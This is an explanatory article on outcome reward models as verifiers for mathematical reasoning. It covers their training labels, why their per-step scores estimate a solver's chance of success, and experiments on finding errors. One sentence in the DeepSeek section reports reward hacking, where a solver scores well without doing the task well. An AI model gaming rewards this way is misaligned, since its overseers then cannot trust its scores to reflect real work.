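# Outcome reward models as verifiers: why they say little about errors in intermediate reasoning steps

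## Outcome reward models, process reward models and the steps they score

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a neural network that scores solutions to problems, usually in mathematics. It is typically a language model with a small added part that turns its internal state into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers train it only on whether each example solution's final answer was right. Developers use the score to choose among several attempts at a problem and to train other models. Some also use it to find where an attempt went wrong, but this use is doubtful because the training data doesn't mark which steps were wrong.

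The *solver* is the language model that writes the solutions; papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy. It writes a *reasoning trace*, a solution divided into *steps* and ending in a final answer. A step is usually a line or a short paragraph containing one inference, but Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that some methods treat a single token (a word or part of one) as a step, and others the entire response. A *prefix* is the problem together with the steps written so far. A *verifier* is anything that assesses a trace or a prefix, from a few lines of code to a large neural network.

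For example, a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, throws away 18 broken ones and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pencils does each class get? Here are three traces a solver might write.

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 pencils | 5 × 12 = 60 pencils | 5 × 12 = 60 pencils |
| Step 2 | 60 − 18 = 42 left | 60 − 18 = 48 left | 60 − 18 = 48 left |
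| Step 3 | 42 ÷ 6 = 7 each | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 each | 48 ÷ 6 = 7 each |
| Final answer | 7 (right) | 8 (wrong) | 7 (right) |

Trace A has no errors. Trace B has a subtraction error that leads to a wrong answer. Trace C has the same subtraction error, but a later division error cancels it, so the final answer is correct.

The *first error* is the earliest step that is false or does not follow, which is step 2 in both B and C. Every prefix that includes that step contains an error. After the first error, it is hard to say which individual steps are correct. Step 3 of trace B does valid arithmetic on a false number, and step 3 of trace C makes an arithmetic mistake that happens to give the true figure. Annotators mostly avoid this problem by stopping at the first error.

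The idea of the ORM comes from OpenAI. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and trained verifiers on sampled solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. A year later at DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They compared the ORM with the *process reward model* (PRM), which is trained on judgements of the steps themselves, and found that the two gave similar rates of wrong answers on GSM8K. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the comparison on MATH, a much harder dataset, with far more human labels, and found the PRM clearly better at picking out correct solutions. They published their roughly 800,000 labels as PRM800K,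 and much more work on PRMs followed.

### Three things that share a name

People now use "outcome reward" for at least three things, and only one of them bears on steps.

The simplest is an *answer checker*, a program that compares the final answer with a reference and returns right or wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, describes a rule-based checker that requires the solver to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases can check the answer. The checker never reads the steps, so traces A and C earn the same reward. Training a solver on these rewards is called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gives "outcome-based RL" as another name for it.

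DeepSeek's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds to the confusion over names by calling its answer checker a "Rule-Based RM" (reward model), although the checker is not learned. *DeepSeek-R1* rules out learned reward models for reasoning tasks, both outcome-based and process-based, on the grounds that they invite reward hacking in large-scale training (the solver finds ways to score well without doing the task well). So a finding about how ORMs score the middle of a solution would not, by itself, apply to the reward that DeepSeek used.

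Strictly speaking, an ORM is a learned model, and most users take only one score from it, at the end of the solution. *V-STaR* (2024) describes it as a model that estimates the probability that a candidate solution is correct. Its purpose is *best-of-N* selection, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict at every token, but at test time they used only the prediction at the last token. This final score can be useful even if the model doesn't check the steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the solver, which they took as a sign that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics.

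The same learned model can also score an unfinished trace after each step, which lets one look for the step where the score drops. Only this one of the three readings gives any indication of where a solution went wrong. Authors do not always make clear which reading they mean. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some papers keep to the original token-by-token design, while others call any verifier an ORM if it predicts whether a completion is correct.

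### What each model learns to predict

Uesato and colleagues define both an ORM and a PRM as language models that output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The two differ in their training labels. The ORM's label after every step records whether the finished trace reached the right answer, while the PRM's label records whether the steps so far are correct. For the pencil problem, the labels after steps 1, 2 and 3 are as follows.

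| | ORM labels | PRM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trace A | correct, correct, correct | correct, correct, correct |
| Trace B | incorrect, incorrect, incorrect | correct, incorrect, incorrect |
| Trace C | correct, correct, correct | correct, incorrect, incorrect |

The ORM's labels mark a correct first step in trace B as wrong and two errors in trace C as correct. Traces B and C are also identical through the end of step 2 but have opposite ORM labels there, so no model can match both. At best, a model can estimate the *value* of the prefix, which is the probability that a given solver, continuing from that point, reaches the right final answer. An ORM's target therefore depends on how the solution will end, rather than on whether the steps already written are correct, which is what a PRM is trained to judge.

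Lightman and colleagues compare the two kinds of label by the information they provide. In their account, both labels show that every step is right when the solution is correct, but when it is incorrect, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while the process label also shows where. This holds for traces A and B but not for C. They acknowledge the problem elsewhere in the paper, noting that answer-checking misgrades solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

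Solvers do write traces like Trace C. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a solver they trained on final answers. In the problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 65, so he falls 55 short. The solver first subtracted 55 from 120, when it should have subtracted 65. It then took the result, 65, as the number of crates sold, subtracted that from 120 and got the correct answer of 55.

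Outcome labels are cruder than process labels, but researchers accept them mostly because they take little work to produce. An answer checker can label any number of sampled solutions, whereas PRM labels in these early studies came from people reading the solutions line by line. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, then counted every step before it as correct and every step from it onward as incorrect. After cleaning, they had 1,560 labelled solutions. Lightman and colleagues had annotators rate each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they ended the task at the first negative step.

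Lambert writes that ORM training does not capture reasoning errors. This is plainly true of the labels, but a model trained to predict whether an answer is wrong might still learn to recognise bad steps if that helps it predict. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their ORM had learned to do this, since spotting a bad step may be easier than computing the answer.

### Measuring whether a verifier finds the error

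Researchers have usually tested verifiers by best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the verifier picks a solution with the right answer from N sampled solutions. This provides little evidence of how well it judges steps, because a verifier could choose well and still be very bad at showing where the rejected solutions went wrong. The result also depends heavily on the solver that generated the solutions.

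*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve openly available language models to problems ranging from GSM8K to mathematical Olympiads. The verifier is given a problem and a solution and must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Steps are numbered from 0, so the correct output is −1 for trace A and 1 for both B and C. In one example from the benchmark, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution states that the cosine repeats every 360°, correctly reduces 568° to 208°, and then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ). That claim has the wrong sign, so the label is 2.

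This benchmark counts miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications as errors. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and worked with reference solutions, but they still often disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same verdict, adding up to two more annotators when the first three disagreed, and they discarded about 30% of the material. For the flawed solutions kept in the hardest subset, the first three annotators had all agreed less than half the time. A verifier's score on Olympiad problems is therefore based only on solutions about which enough experts could agree.

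The headline measure is an F1 score. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions for which it returns −1. Then F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A solution counts as flawed if any step is wrong, whatever its final answer, so trace C counts as flawed. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of *a* and *b*. A verifier with *a* = 30% and *b* = 90% gets 45%, where an ordinary average would give 60%. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5% across the four subsets. o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that they prompted to criticise solutions, averaged 87.9%. They evaluated PRMs and prompted language models, but no ORMs.

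To apply the test to a model that outputs scores, someone has to choose a threshold, and the first step that scores below it becomes the verifier's guess. Zheng and colleagues did this for two of the PRMs, using the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K subset. The procedure matters for ORMs because a model can get an F1 of 0 in two opposite ways. If it scores every step of every trace well above the threshold, it returns −1 each time, so *b* is 100%, *a* is 0 and F1 is 0. If it scores every step below the threshold, it picks the first step of every solution as the error, so *b* is 0 and F1 is again 0. The two accuracies therefore have to be read separately to tell whether a low F1 comes from missing errors or from flagging correct steps.

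A threshold also tests whether a score is low, not whether it has fallen. Cobbe and colleagues published five solutions with each token coloured by the verifier's score. In one that is correct throughout, the score begins uncertain and rises as the solution proceeds, so a low score near the start of a trace does not necessarily indicate a mistake. A threshold of 0.5 would also miss a score that drops from 0.95 to 0.6 in response to a bad step.

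The test of an ORM is therefore whether its score falls at the first error. The coloured solutions give some evidence each way. In one, the score sinks as the solution goes on and is very low after the solver gives the money spent as $64 when the items add up to $88. In another, the solver takes 400 off the price of the wrong jewel in the second step, and the verifier still rates the solution as correct. Cobbe and colleagues picked the five solutions by hand, so these examples cannot show which behaviour is typical. On the pencil problem, the score of an ORM that tracks errors would hold steady or rise through trace A and drop at step 2 of traces B and C. Trace C is the hardest case, because every prefix of a trace like that is labelled "correct" in training.

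## How one label on the final answer becomes a score for every step

Every step in a trace gets the same label when an ORM is trained, but the ORM's scores can still rise and fall from one step to the next. This is because many traces begin the same way and end differently, so the same opening appears in training with both labels.

### Building the training set

Training a verifier starts with a solver and a set of problems with known answers. Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on the GSM8K training problems. They stopped after two epochs (passes through the data) because further training made the solver's attempts too similar, and a verifier needs varied examples. They then sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, or about 750,000 in total. They gave each solution a label *z*, equal to 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't.

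Every position in the trace where the model makes a prediction then gets the same label, *z*. Cobbe and colleagues attached it to every token of the solution and left the tokens of the problem statement out of the loss. Lightman and colleagues did the same on MATH, without balancing the right and wrong solutions the solver produced. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem and attached the label only after each step. These versions differ in how often the model makes a prediction, but it always predicts *z*.

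The prediction of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is the model's output for one reserved token in its vocabulary, shifted and scaled by two learned numbers. They also kept training the verifier to predict the next word of solutions, which improved its choices.

Write *h*ₜ for the prefix that ends after step *t*, and *s*(*h*ₜ) for the model's score there. For a trace with *T* steps, the cross-entropy loss is

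loss = −Σₜ [ *z* log *s*(*h*ₜ) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *s*(*h*ₜ)) ], summed over *t* = 1 to *T*.

A score near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss if the answer was right and a lot if it was wrong. Cobbe and colleagues actually used squared error, (*s* − *z*)², and reported that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

These language models process text from left to right, so the score after step 2 depends only on the problem and the first two steps. But the label at that point depends on everything the solver wrote afterwards, so the model has to predict the outcome from a partial solution.

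### Scoring every token or only the whole solution

A verifier can also be trained to make a single prediction at the end of a solution, without copying the label to every token. Cobbe and colleagues compared the two designs by having each verifier rank sampled solutions to test problems and checking whether the top-ranked one was correct. The verifier that predicted after every token learned more slowly at first, since judging a partial solution is harder and noisier than judging a complete one, but by the end its top-ranked solutions were correct more often. It was also still improving late in training, when the whole-solution verifier had already begun to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones.

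They hypothesised that the extra predictions encourage the model to judge the reasoning throughout a solution instead of memorising the final answer. A later experiment in the same paper makes this less persuasive. With 20% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the whole-solution verifier reached a similar level to the every-token verifier, which improved only slightly. Much of the benefit of copying the label may therefore have been protection against overfitting, which dropout provides without mid-solution predictions.

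The test again involved choosing among finished solutions, so it gives no direct evidence on whether the every-token scores fell in the right places. Copying the label to every token does ensure that mid-solution scores have a training target, whereas a verifier trained only at the end has no target there and its mid-solution outputs could be anything.

### The score that minimises the loss

Suppose that a particular prefix *h* appears many times in the training data, and that a fraction *q* of the traces passing through it end with the right answer. The average cross-entropy loss at that prefix is

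−[ *q* log *s* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*) ].

Its derivative with respect to *s* is −*q*/*s* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero only when *s* = *q*. The squared error has its minimum in the same place, because its average is (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) and the second term doesn't depend on the score. With either loss, then, a model flexible enough to set each prefix's score separately does best with

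*s*(*h*) = E[*z* | *h*],

the expected label given the prefix. Since *z* is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that the trace will end with the right answer. With enough samples, it is the value of the prefix under the solver that generated the data.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved this for squared error in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They point out that the same function assesses the result of a finished solution and forecasts the result of an unfinished one. They wanted the forecast because they were using the model to decide which unfinished solutions to continue.

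In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion from reinforcement learning. If a solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no reward before that, its expected reward from a given prefix is its probability of answering correctly. They add the solver's symbol as a subscript to the ORM because training on another solver's traces would produce a different ORM.

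A perfect ORM therefore estimates the chance that the solver will reach the right answer, not whether the steps so far are correct. It gives a low score to a flawless prefix if the solver usually fails at what comes next, and a high score to a prefix with a mistake in it if the solver usually reaches the right answer anyway. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes the same point about reward models in general, stating that the conditional expectation captures the expected outcome after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality".

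Before the solver has written anything, the ideal score is its success rate on that problem. This helps explain why the score of one correct solution in Cobbe and colleagues' coloured examples began uncertain and climbed. They attribute this pattern to the large fraction of incorrect samples in the verifier's training data.

The choice of training traces also matters, because *q* is a fraction of the traces in the dataset. If someone has filtered them, the ideal score is the success rate after filtering. Lightman and colleagues decided against training an ORM on the PRM800K solutions alone for this reason. To get the most from their annotators, they had selected wrong solutions that looked convincing, and only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase of collection ended correctly. An ORM fitted to that set would underestimate how often the solver succeeds.

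### What the label on a failed trace leaves out

If a ten-step trace has its first error at step 6 and its final answer is wrong, all ten prefixes get the label 0, even though those ending at steps 1 to 5 contain no error. The labels would be the same if the first error were at step 1 or step 10, so this trace's labels don't show where the first error is.

This kind of mislabelling is not rare. In the main phase of PRM800K, annotators judged 74.1% of the steps they labelled to be correct, even though few of the solutions reached a correct final answer. Outcome labels would have marked many of those correct steps as wrong. The percentage is not necessarily typical, because the solutions were chosen for being convincing and the annotators stopped at the first bad step.

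Lightman and colleagues describe the difficulty as credit assignment, because an ORM has to work out where failed solutions went wrong to generalise well. They add that a negative label provides little information on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere. As a rough illustration, if a solver fails a problem 95% of the time, learning that one more attempt failed provides about 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first error provides about 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues believe that easier credit assignment explains why their PRM did so well.

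An ORM can still learn something about where an error occurs by comparing traces. Suppose many traces share the same five sound steps. If most of those that continue correctly succeed and most of those with the bad sixth step fail, the average label is high before the error and low after it. But exact matches quickly become rare as the shared prefix gets longer. In Yu and colleagues' formula, the best score on a finite dataset is the average label over all traces with an identical prefix, and they note that its precision depends on the sampling. With *n* such traces, the standard error is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). When *q* is 0.5, that is 0.05 for 100 traces and 0.5 for a single trace, which is too large to be useful.

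*Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three solutions to one problem, one right and two wrong. The tokens that all three share have an average label of 1/3. After one wrong solution branches off, the tokens shared by the remaining two have an average label of 1/2. Once those two diverge, the average for each is its own label, 1 for the right solution and 0 for the wrong one.

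Most long prefixes are in that last position. A model with enough capacity could therefore fit the training set by memorising which traces failed and scoring 0 at every unique prefix in them. Its training loss would be close to the lowest possible, but its scores would carry no information about the steps of a new solution. To approach the true value, the model has to give similar scores to different prefixes that share relevant features. It might learn, for instance, that a wrong subtraction tends to precede a wrong answer, whatever the problem is about. Training for a single epoch and using dropout both make memorisation harder. Even so, Cobbe and colleagues found no benefit from verification when the training set was small. They believed that the verifier overfitted to the correct answers before it learned more general properties of correct reasoning.

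Lee and colleagues' remedy is to replace each copied label with the average label of the sampled traces that share the prefix. This sounds like a different target, but with the squared error it is the same one. For *m* traces that share a prefix and have average label *z̄*,

Σ(*zᵢ* − *s*)² = *m*(*z̄* − *s*)² + Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)².

The last term doesn't involve the score, so over the whole dataset the two losses differ only by a constant. Averaging can make training updates less noisy, which may well help in practice, but it doesn't correct a bias in the ORM's target and has no effect on a prefix that appears only once.

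They also measured how close trained models come to the true value on GSM8K test problems. For solvers based on Mistral 7B, a small open model, the ORM's root-mean-square error was 0.28 with the base version and 0.25 with one fine-tuned on extra mathematics data. Their own model's errors were 0.26 and 0.24. These figures probably overstate the ORM's error, because the "true" values came from the same kind of counting over 256 sampled solutions per problem. Where a prefix appeared in only one solution, the reference value was 0 or 1, so even a perfect ORM would have shown a sizeable error there.

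Nikulkov ran a related check on a model trained with extra loss terms that pull each intermediate score towards the final one. The model's intermediate scores came closer to the conditional expectation as the prefix got longer, but never matched it exactly.

### How far an ideal score can move

Even a perfect ORM has limited room to react to individual steps. Let *V*ₜ be the ideal score after *t* steps, with *V*₀ the score before the first. If one averages *V*ₜ₊₁ over all the next steps the solver might write, weighted by their probabilities, the result must be *V*ₜ:

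E[*V*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ] = *V*ₜ.

An ideal score should equal the expected value of the score after the next step. Otherwise the current estimate would be predictably too high or too low. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*, and Nikulkov proves that ideal intermediate scores form one.

The limit follows in two lines of algebra. Because of the martingale property, the expected squared change at a step is E[*V*ₜ₊₁²] − E[*V*ₜ²]. Adding these up over the whole trace cancels everything except the two ends, leaving E[*V*_T²] − *V*₀². At the end the answer is known, so *V*_T is just *z*. Since *z*² = *z* and its expected value is *V*₀,

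E[ Σₜ (*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ)² ] = *V*₀ − *V*₀² = *V*₀(1 − *V*₀) ≤ 1/4.

The maximum of 1/4 occurs when the solver starts with an even chance of success. Economists use the same result to study how people revise their beliefs. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes it as an equality between expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty, which holds whatever process generates the information. The paper uses it to look for overreaction in betting and financial markets, where prices that move too much relative to the uncertainty they resolve cannot be rational forecasts. One could check an ORM in the same way, because if its scores move by more than *V*₀(1 − *V*₀) on average, some of that movement is noise.

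Dividing the total by the number of steps and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square change per step.

| Steps in the trace | Solver starts with a 50% chance | Solver starts with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In a long trace, the ideal score therefore changes very little at a typical step. If a learned model's errors fluctuated by 0.1 from one step to the next, they would hide most of the real changes in a 50-step trace, including many that reflect something the solver got right or wrong.

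But these are averages over steps and traces, and a single decisive error can still cause a large drop. Suppose a 50-step solution has one risky step, which the solver gets right 90% of the time. A mistake there always makes the final answer wrong, and every other step is safe. The ideal score stays at 0.9 until the risky step, then rises to 1 if the solver gets it right and falls to 0 if not. The expected squared change is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is the total that the formula allows. The average movement per step is tiny, but the drop to 0 still shows exactly where the error occurred.

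The limit is tighter when mistakes are common. Let *ε* be the chance that the solver makes a mistake at any given step, and let *g* be the gap between the average ideal score after a sound step and after a mistaken one. That gap contributes at least *ε*(1 − *ε*)*g*² to the expected squared change at the step. Summed over *T* steps, these contributions cannot exceed 1/4, so the root-mean-square gap is at most 1/(2√(*Tε*(1 − *ε*))). For a 50-step trace, this bound is 0.71 if the solver makes mistakes at 1% of steps, but only 0.24 at 10%. Intuitively, if a solver makes many mistakes in every trace, most of them can't have much effect on whether it succeeds.

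### The scores for traces A, B and C

The pencil problem shows how scores can vary from step to step even when every step in a trace has the same label. Traces B and C contain the same subtraction error at step 2, but every step of B is labeled 0, while every step of C is labeled 1, as in A.

Suppose these traces are among 100 sampled traces, all of which start with 5 × 12 = 60. In 70 of them the solver correctly gets 42 at the second step, and 66 of those end with the right answer. In the other 30 it gets 48, and only one, trace C, ends with the right answer. The overall success rate is 67%, but it is 66/70, or 94%, among traces with 42 at step 2 and 1/30, or 3%, among those with 48.

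| | Before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Trace B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Trace C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 1 |

The ideal score falls sharply at the first error in both B and C. Most traces that share B's correct first step succeed, so that step scores 0.67 even though its label is 0. C's first error scores only 0.03 despite its label of 1, because most traces that share it fail. The ideal ORM is wrong only at the last step of C, where a second mistake raises the score from 0.03 to 1.

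An ORM can score the steps of a trace differently even though they all have the same label. In this example, a model that ignored the steps and gave all 100 traces a score of 0.67 would have an average squared error of 0.22 at step 2. A model that took the subtraction into account would reduce this to 0.05. The loss therefore favours a model that responds to the error, even though no label marks where the error is. This is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, in which their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They caution that this result may be specific to the dataset.

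Correct and incorrect steps could get nearly equal scores if the error made little difference to the solver's chances of success. If the solver were so bad at division that only 2 of the 70 traces with 42 succeeded, the score after step 2 would be about 0.03 whether the subtraction was right or wrong. If it checked its work well enough to recover from the error in 28 of the 30 traces with 48, the scores would be 0.94 after a correct subtraction and 0.93 after an incorrect one. The scores could also be nearly equal if the error mattered a great deal but the model had failed to learn to recognise it from examples that each appear only once.

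## Why the score depends on the solver as well as on the step

An error lowers an ideal ORM's score only as much as it lowers the solver's chance of reaching the right answer, so the same error can cause a large drop with one solver and almost none with another. Let *g* be the solver's chance of success from a sound prefix, and *b* its chance from a flawed one, meaning a prefix that contains an error. An ideal ORM scores sound prefixes at *g* on average and flawed ones at *b*, so the average scores differ by only *g* − *b*.

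### How much the final answer reveals about a prefix

Suppose half of the prefixes are flawed. Finding out whether a particular prefix is sound is then worth exactly one bit of information. The final answer supplies some fraction of that bit. To calculate it, let

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

be the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *p*. The overall success rate is (*g* + *b*)/2. Someone who knows nothing about the prefix has uncertainty H((*g* + *b*)/2) about the outcome, and someone who knows whether it is sound has, on average, [H(*g*) + H(*b*)]/2. The difference is the information that soundness and outcome share:

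I = H((*g* + *b*)/2) − [H(*g*) + H(*b*)]/2.

This quantity is symmetric, so it also measures how much information the outcome gives about soundness. For example, a competent solver that rarely recovers from a mistake might have *g* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05. Its overall success rate is 0.475, and H(0.475) = 0.998. The average of H(0.9) = 0.469 and H(0.05) = 0.286 is 0.378. The outcome therefore gives 0.998 − 0.378 = 0.62 bits of information about whether the prefix was sound. The table shows the same calculation for two other solvers.

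| Solver | *g* | *b* | *g* − *b* | H((*g* + *b*)/2) | [H(*g*) + H(*b*)]/2 | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, rarely recovers | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.998 | 0.378 | 0.62 |
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.02 |
| Repairs its mistakes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.03 |

An ideal ORM for the weak solver gives all steps nearly the same low score, because the solver usually fails even from a flawless prefix. For the solver that repairs its mistakes, the scores are also nearly the same across steps, but high. With a threshold of 0.5, the first ORM would flag every step and the second would flag none, so both would get an F1 of 0 on an error-finding test.

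Outcomes from either solver give little information about whether the prefix was flawed, and the more informative outcome differs between the two. With the weak solver, a success lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 25%, but only one attempt in ten succeeds. A failure raises it only to 53%. With the repairing solver, a failure raises the probability from 50% to 71%, but only 17.5% of attempts fail. A success lowers it only to 45%.

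Enough data would reveal even a small gap in success rates. For the rates from one sound and one flawed prefix to differ by two standard errors would take about 70 continuations from each prefix with the weak solver, about 50 with the repairing solver, and one or two with the competent solver. But an ORM's training data rarely contains the same long prefix twice, and even model errors much smaller than those Lee and colleagues measured could obscure a gap of 0.10.

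Real solvers also have a different *g* and *b* on every problem. A flawed prefix might score 0.75 on an easy problem while a sound one scores 0.15 on a hard problem, so a single threshold between those scores would misclassify both. Comparing each score with the previous one in the same trace avoids this, but the drop to look for is at most *g* − *b* for that problem.

### Pessimism in a weak solver's ORM

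Havrilla and colleagues encountered the weak-solver problem in 2024 while trying to get language models to correct their own solutions to word problems. They needed a verifier to decide which drafts to correct and where to start. An ORM worked well for choosing the drafts. To decide where to start, they treated the first step scoring 0.5 or less as the error, but found that this flagged many valid steps.

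They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's openly available Llama 2 as solvers for GSM8K and for SVAMP, a set of word problems that mostly need three steps or fewer. To strengthen each solver, they sampled 96 solutions per question, retrained it on the ones with right answers, and repeated this until accuracy stopped improving. Even then, the solvers answered only 48.5% (7B) and 53% (13B) of GSM8K questions correctly on a single attempt. On SVAMP, they answered 58% and 69% correctly.

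Havrilla and colleagues say the ORM raises false alarms because it acts as the solver's value function. If a solver almost always fails at division, the ORM will give a division problem a low score before the solver writes anything. They call the ORM overly pessimistic and say it "hallucinates" error steps in such cases, but the low score is correct as a forecast of how the solver will do.

This doesn't explain all of the pessimism. On the GSM8K training set, the 7B ORM classified 42% of correct solutions as incorrect. An ideal ORM would give a finished solution with the right answer a score of 1, however hard the problem was. The trained model presumably relied on how difficult the problem looked, which is easier to learn than checking the work.

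The ORM also scored higher on a solver's solutions when it had been trained on that solver's traces. Havrilla and colleagues trained one 7B ORM on traces from the strengthened solver and another on traces from a version that had received only ordinary fine-tuning. On the strengthened solver's solutions, the matching ORM scored 0.64 and the other 0.58. On the fine-tuned solver's solutions, the matching ORM scored 0.56 and the other 0.51.

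Their remedy was a *stepwise ORM*, which aims at the value function of an ideal solver that can finish the problem from any valid prefix. For such a solver *g* is 1, and *b* is 0 wherever the error leads to a wrong answer. No such solver was available, so they approximated it by giving the real one several tries. From each step of a solution they sampled eight continuations, and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. They then made three adjustments:

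- If a step was labelled correct, they relabelled all the steps before it as correct too.
- They accepted a continuation as evidence only if it made use of the intermediate results before it.
- They balanced correct and incorrect labels at each prefix length, since otherwise the model could do well by approving early steps and rejecting late ones.

The results on test questions were as follows.

| | GSM8K 7B | GSM8K 13B | SVAMP 7B | SVAMP 13B |
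|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy: ORM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Step accuracy: balanced ORM | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Step accuracy: stepwise ORM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Final-answer accuracy: ORM | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Final-answer accuracy: balanced ORM | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Final-answer accuracy: stepwise ORM | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Between 45% and 55% of the test labels were positive, so guessing would score about 0.5. The ordinary ORM did far better than that on steps, so its scores were pessimistic but far from uniform. It also beat the stepwise ORM on final answers in every column. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this partly to its tendency to predict failure whenever a problem involves something the solver is bad at, which hurt it on steps but helps it predict whether final answers are correct.

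The SVAMP results fit the *g* − *b* account. The 13B solver was 11 points more accurate there than the 7B one, and its ORM was 8 points more accurate on steps. On GSM8K, the larger solver was less than 5 points more accurate, and its ORM was no better. However, there are only four pairs of models, and SVAMP's shorter solutions probably made the steps easier to judge anyway.

A more serious concern is that the step labels in the test set came from the same eight-continuation procedure as the stepwise ORM's training labels. The procedure counted a valid step as wrong if all eight of the solver's continuations failed, and an invalid step as right if even one reached the correct answer. Havrilla and colleagues labelled 257 steps from 64 GSM8K solutions by hand, and their labels matched the procedure's 94% of the time. This suggests the labels are mostly reliable, but the remaining 6% is about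 as large as the stepwise ORM's lead on GSM8K, so some of that lead may come from predicting the procedure's mistakes.

Better error locations helped only a little. When the model correcting a wrong GSM8K draft was given the stepwise ORM's error location, it fixed 21.1% (7B) and 28.3% (13B) of drafts, compared with 18.2% and 26.2% when given the ordinary ORM's location. Rewriting the draft without a location fixed 20.3% and 28.1%. The best system produced corrections with and without a location, then used the ordinary ORM to choose among them and the original draft. This raised the 13B solver's accuracy from 53% to 65%.

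The eight-try rule particularly suits weak solvers. A prefix with success rate *p* is labelled correct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. For the weak solver in the first table, this moves *g* from 0.15 to 0.73 and *b* from 0.05 to 0.34. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.39, and the label carries about 0.11 bits of information about soundness, compared with 0.02 for a single outcome. But for the solver that repairs its mistakes, a success rate of 0.75 becomes 0.99998, so practically every flawed prefix is labelled correct and the small gap that existed disappears. Havrilla and colleagues' requirement that continuations use the earlier results would catch some of these cases, but they had little reason to worry about the problem with their Llama 2 solvers.

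### Why balancing the labels did not help

The balanced ORM in the table was an attempt to correct the pessimism with less compute. Havrilla and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each question, so that hard problems would no longer start with a low score. As intended, the model gave every question about a 50% chance of success. But its step accuracy was within two points of the ordinary ORM's in every column, and it did worse on final answers.

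Balancing multiplies the odds of success at every prefix of a question by (1 − *m*)/*m*, where *m* is the solver's success rate on that question. For the weak solver *m* is 0.10, so the odds go up ninefold and the ideal scores of 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.61 and 0.32. The threshold of 0.5 now falls between them, which should help. But because the multiplier is the same for every prefix of the question, their ranking doesn't change, and balancing adds no evidence about where a failed trace went wrong. Balancing by discarding surplus failures slightly reduces the evidence.

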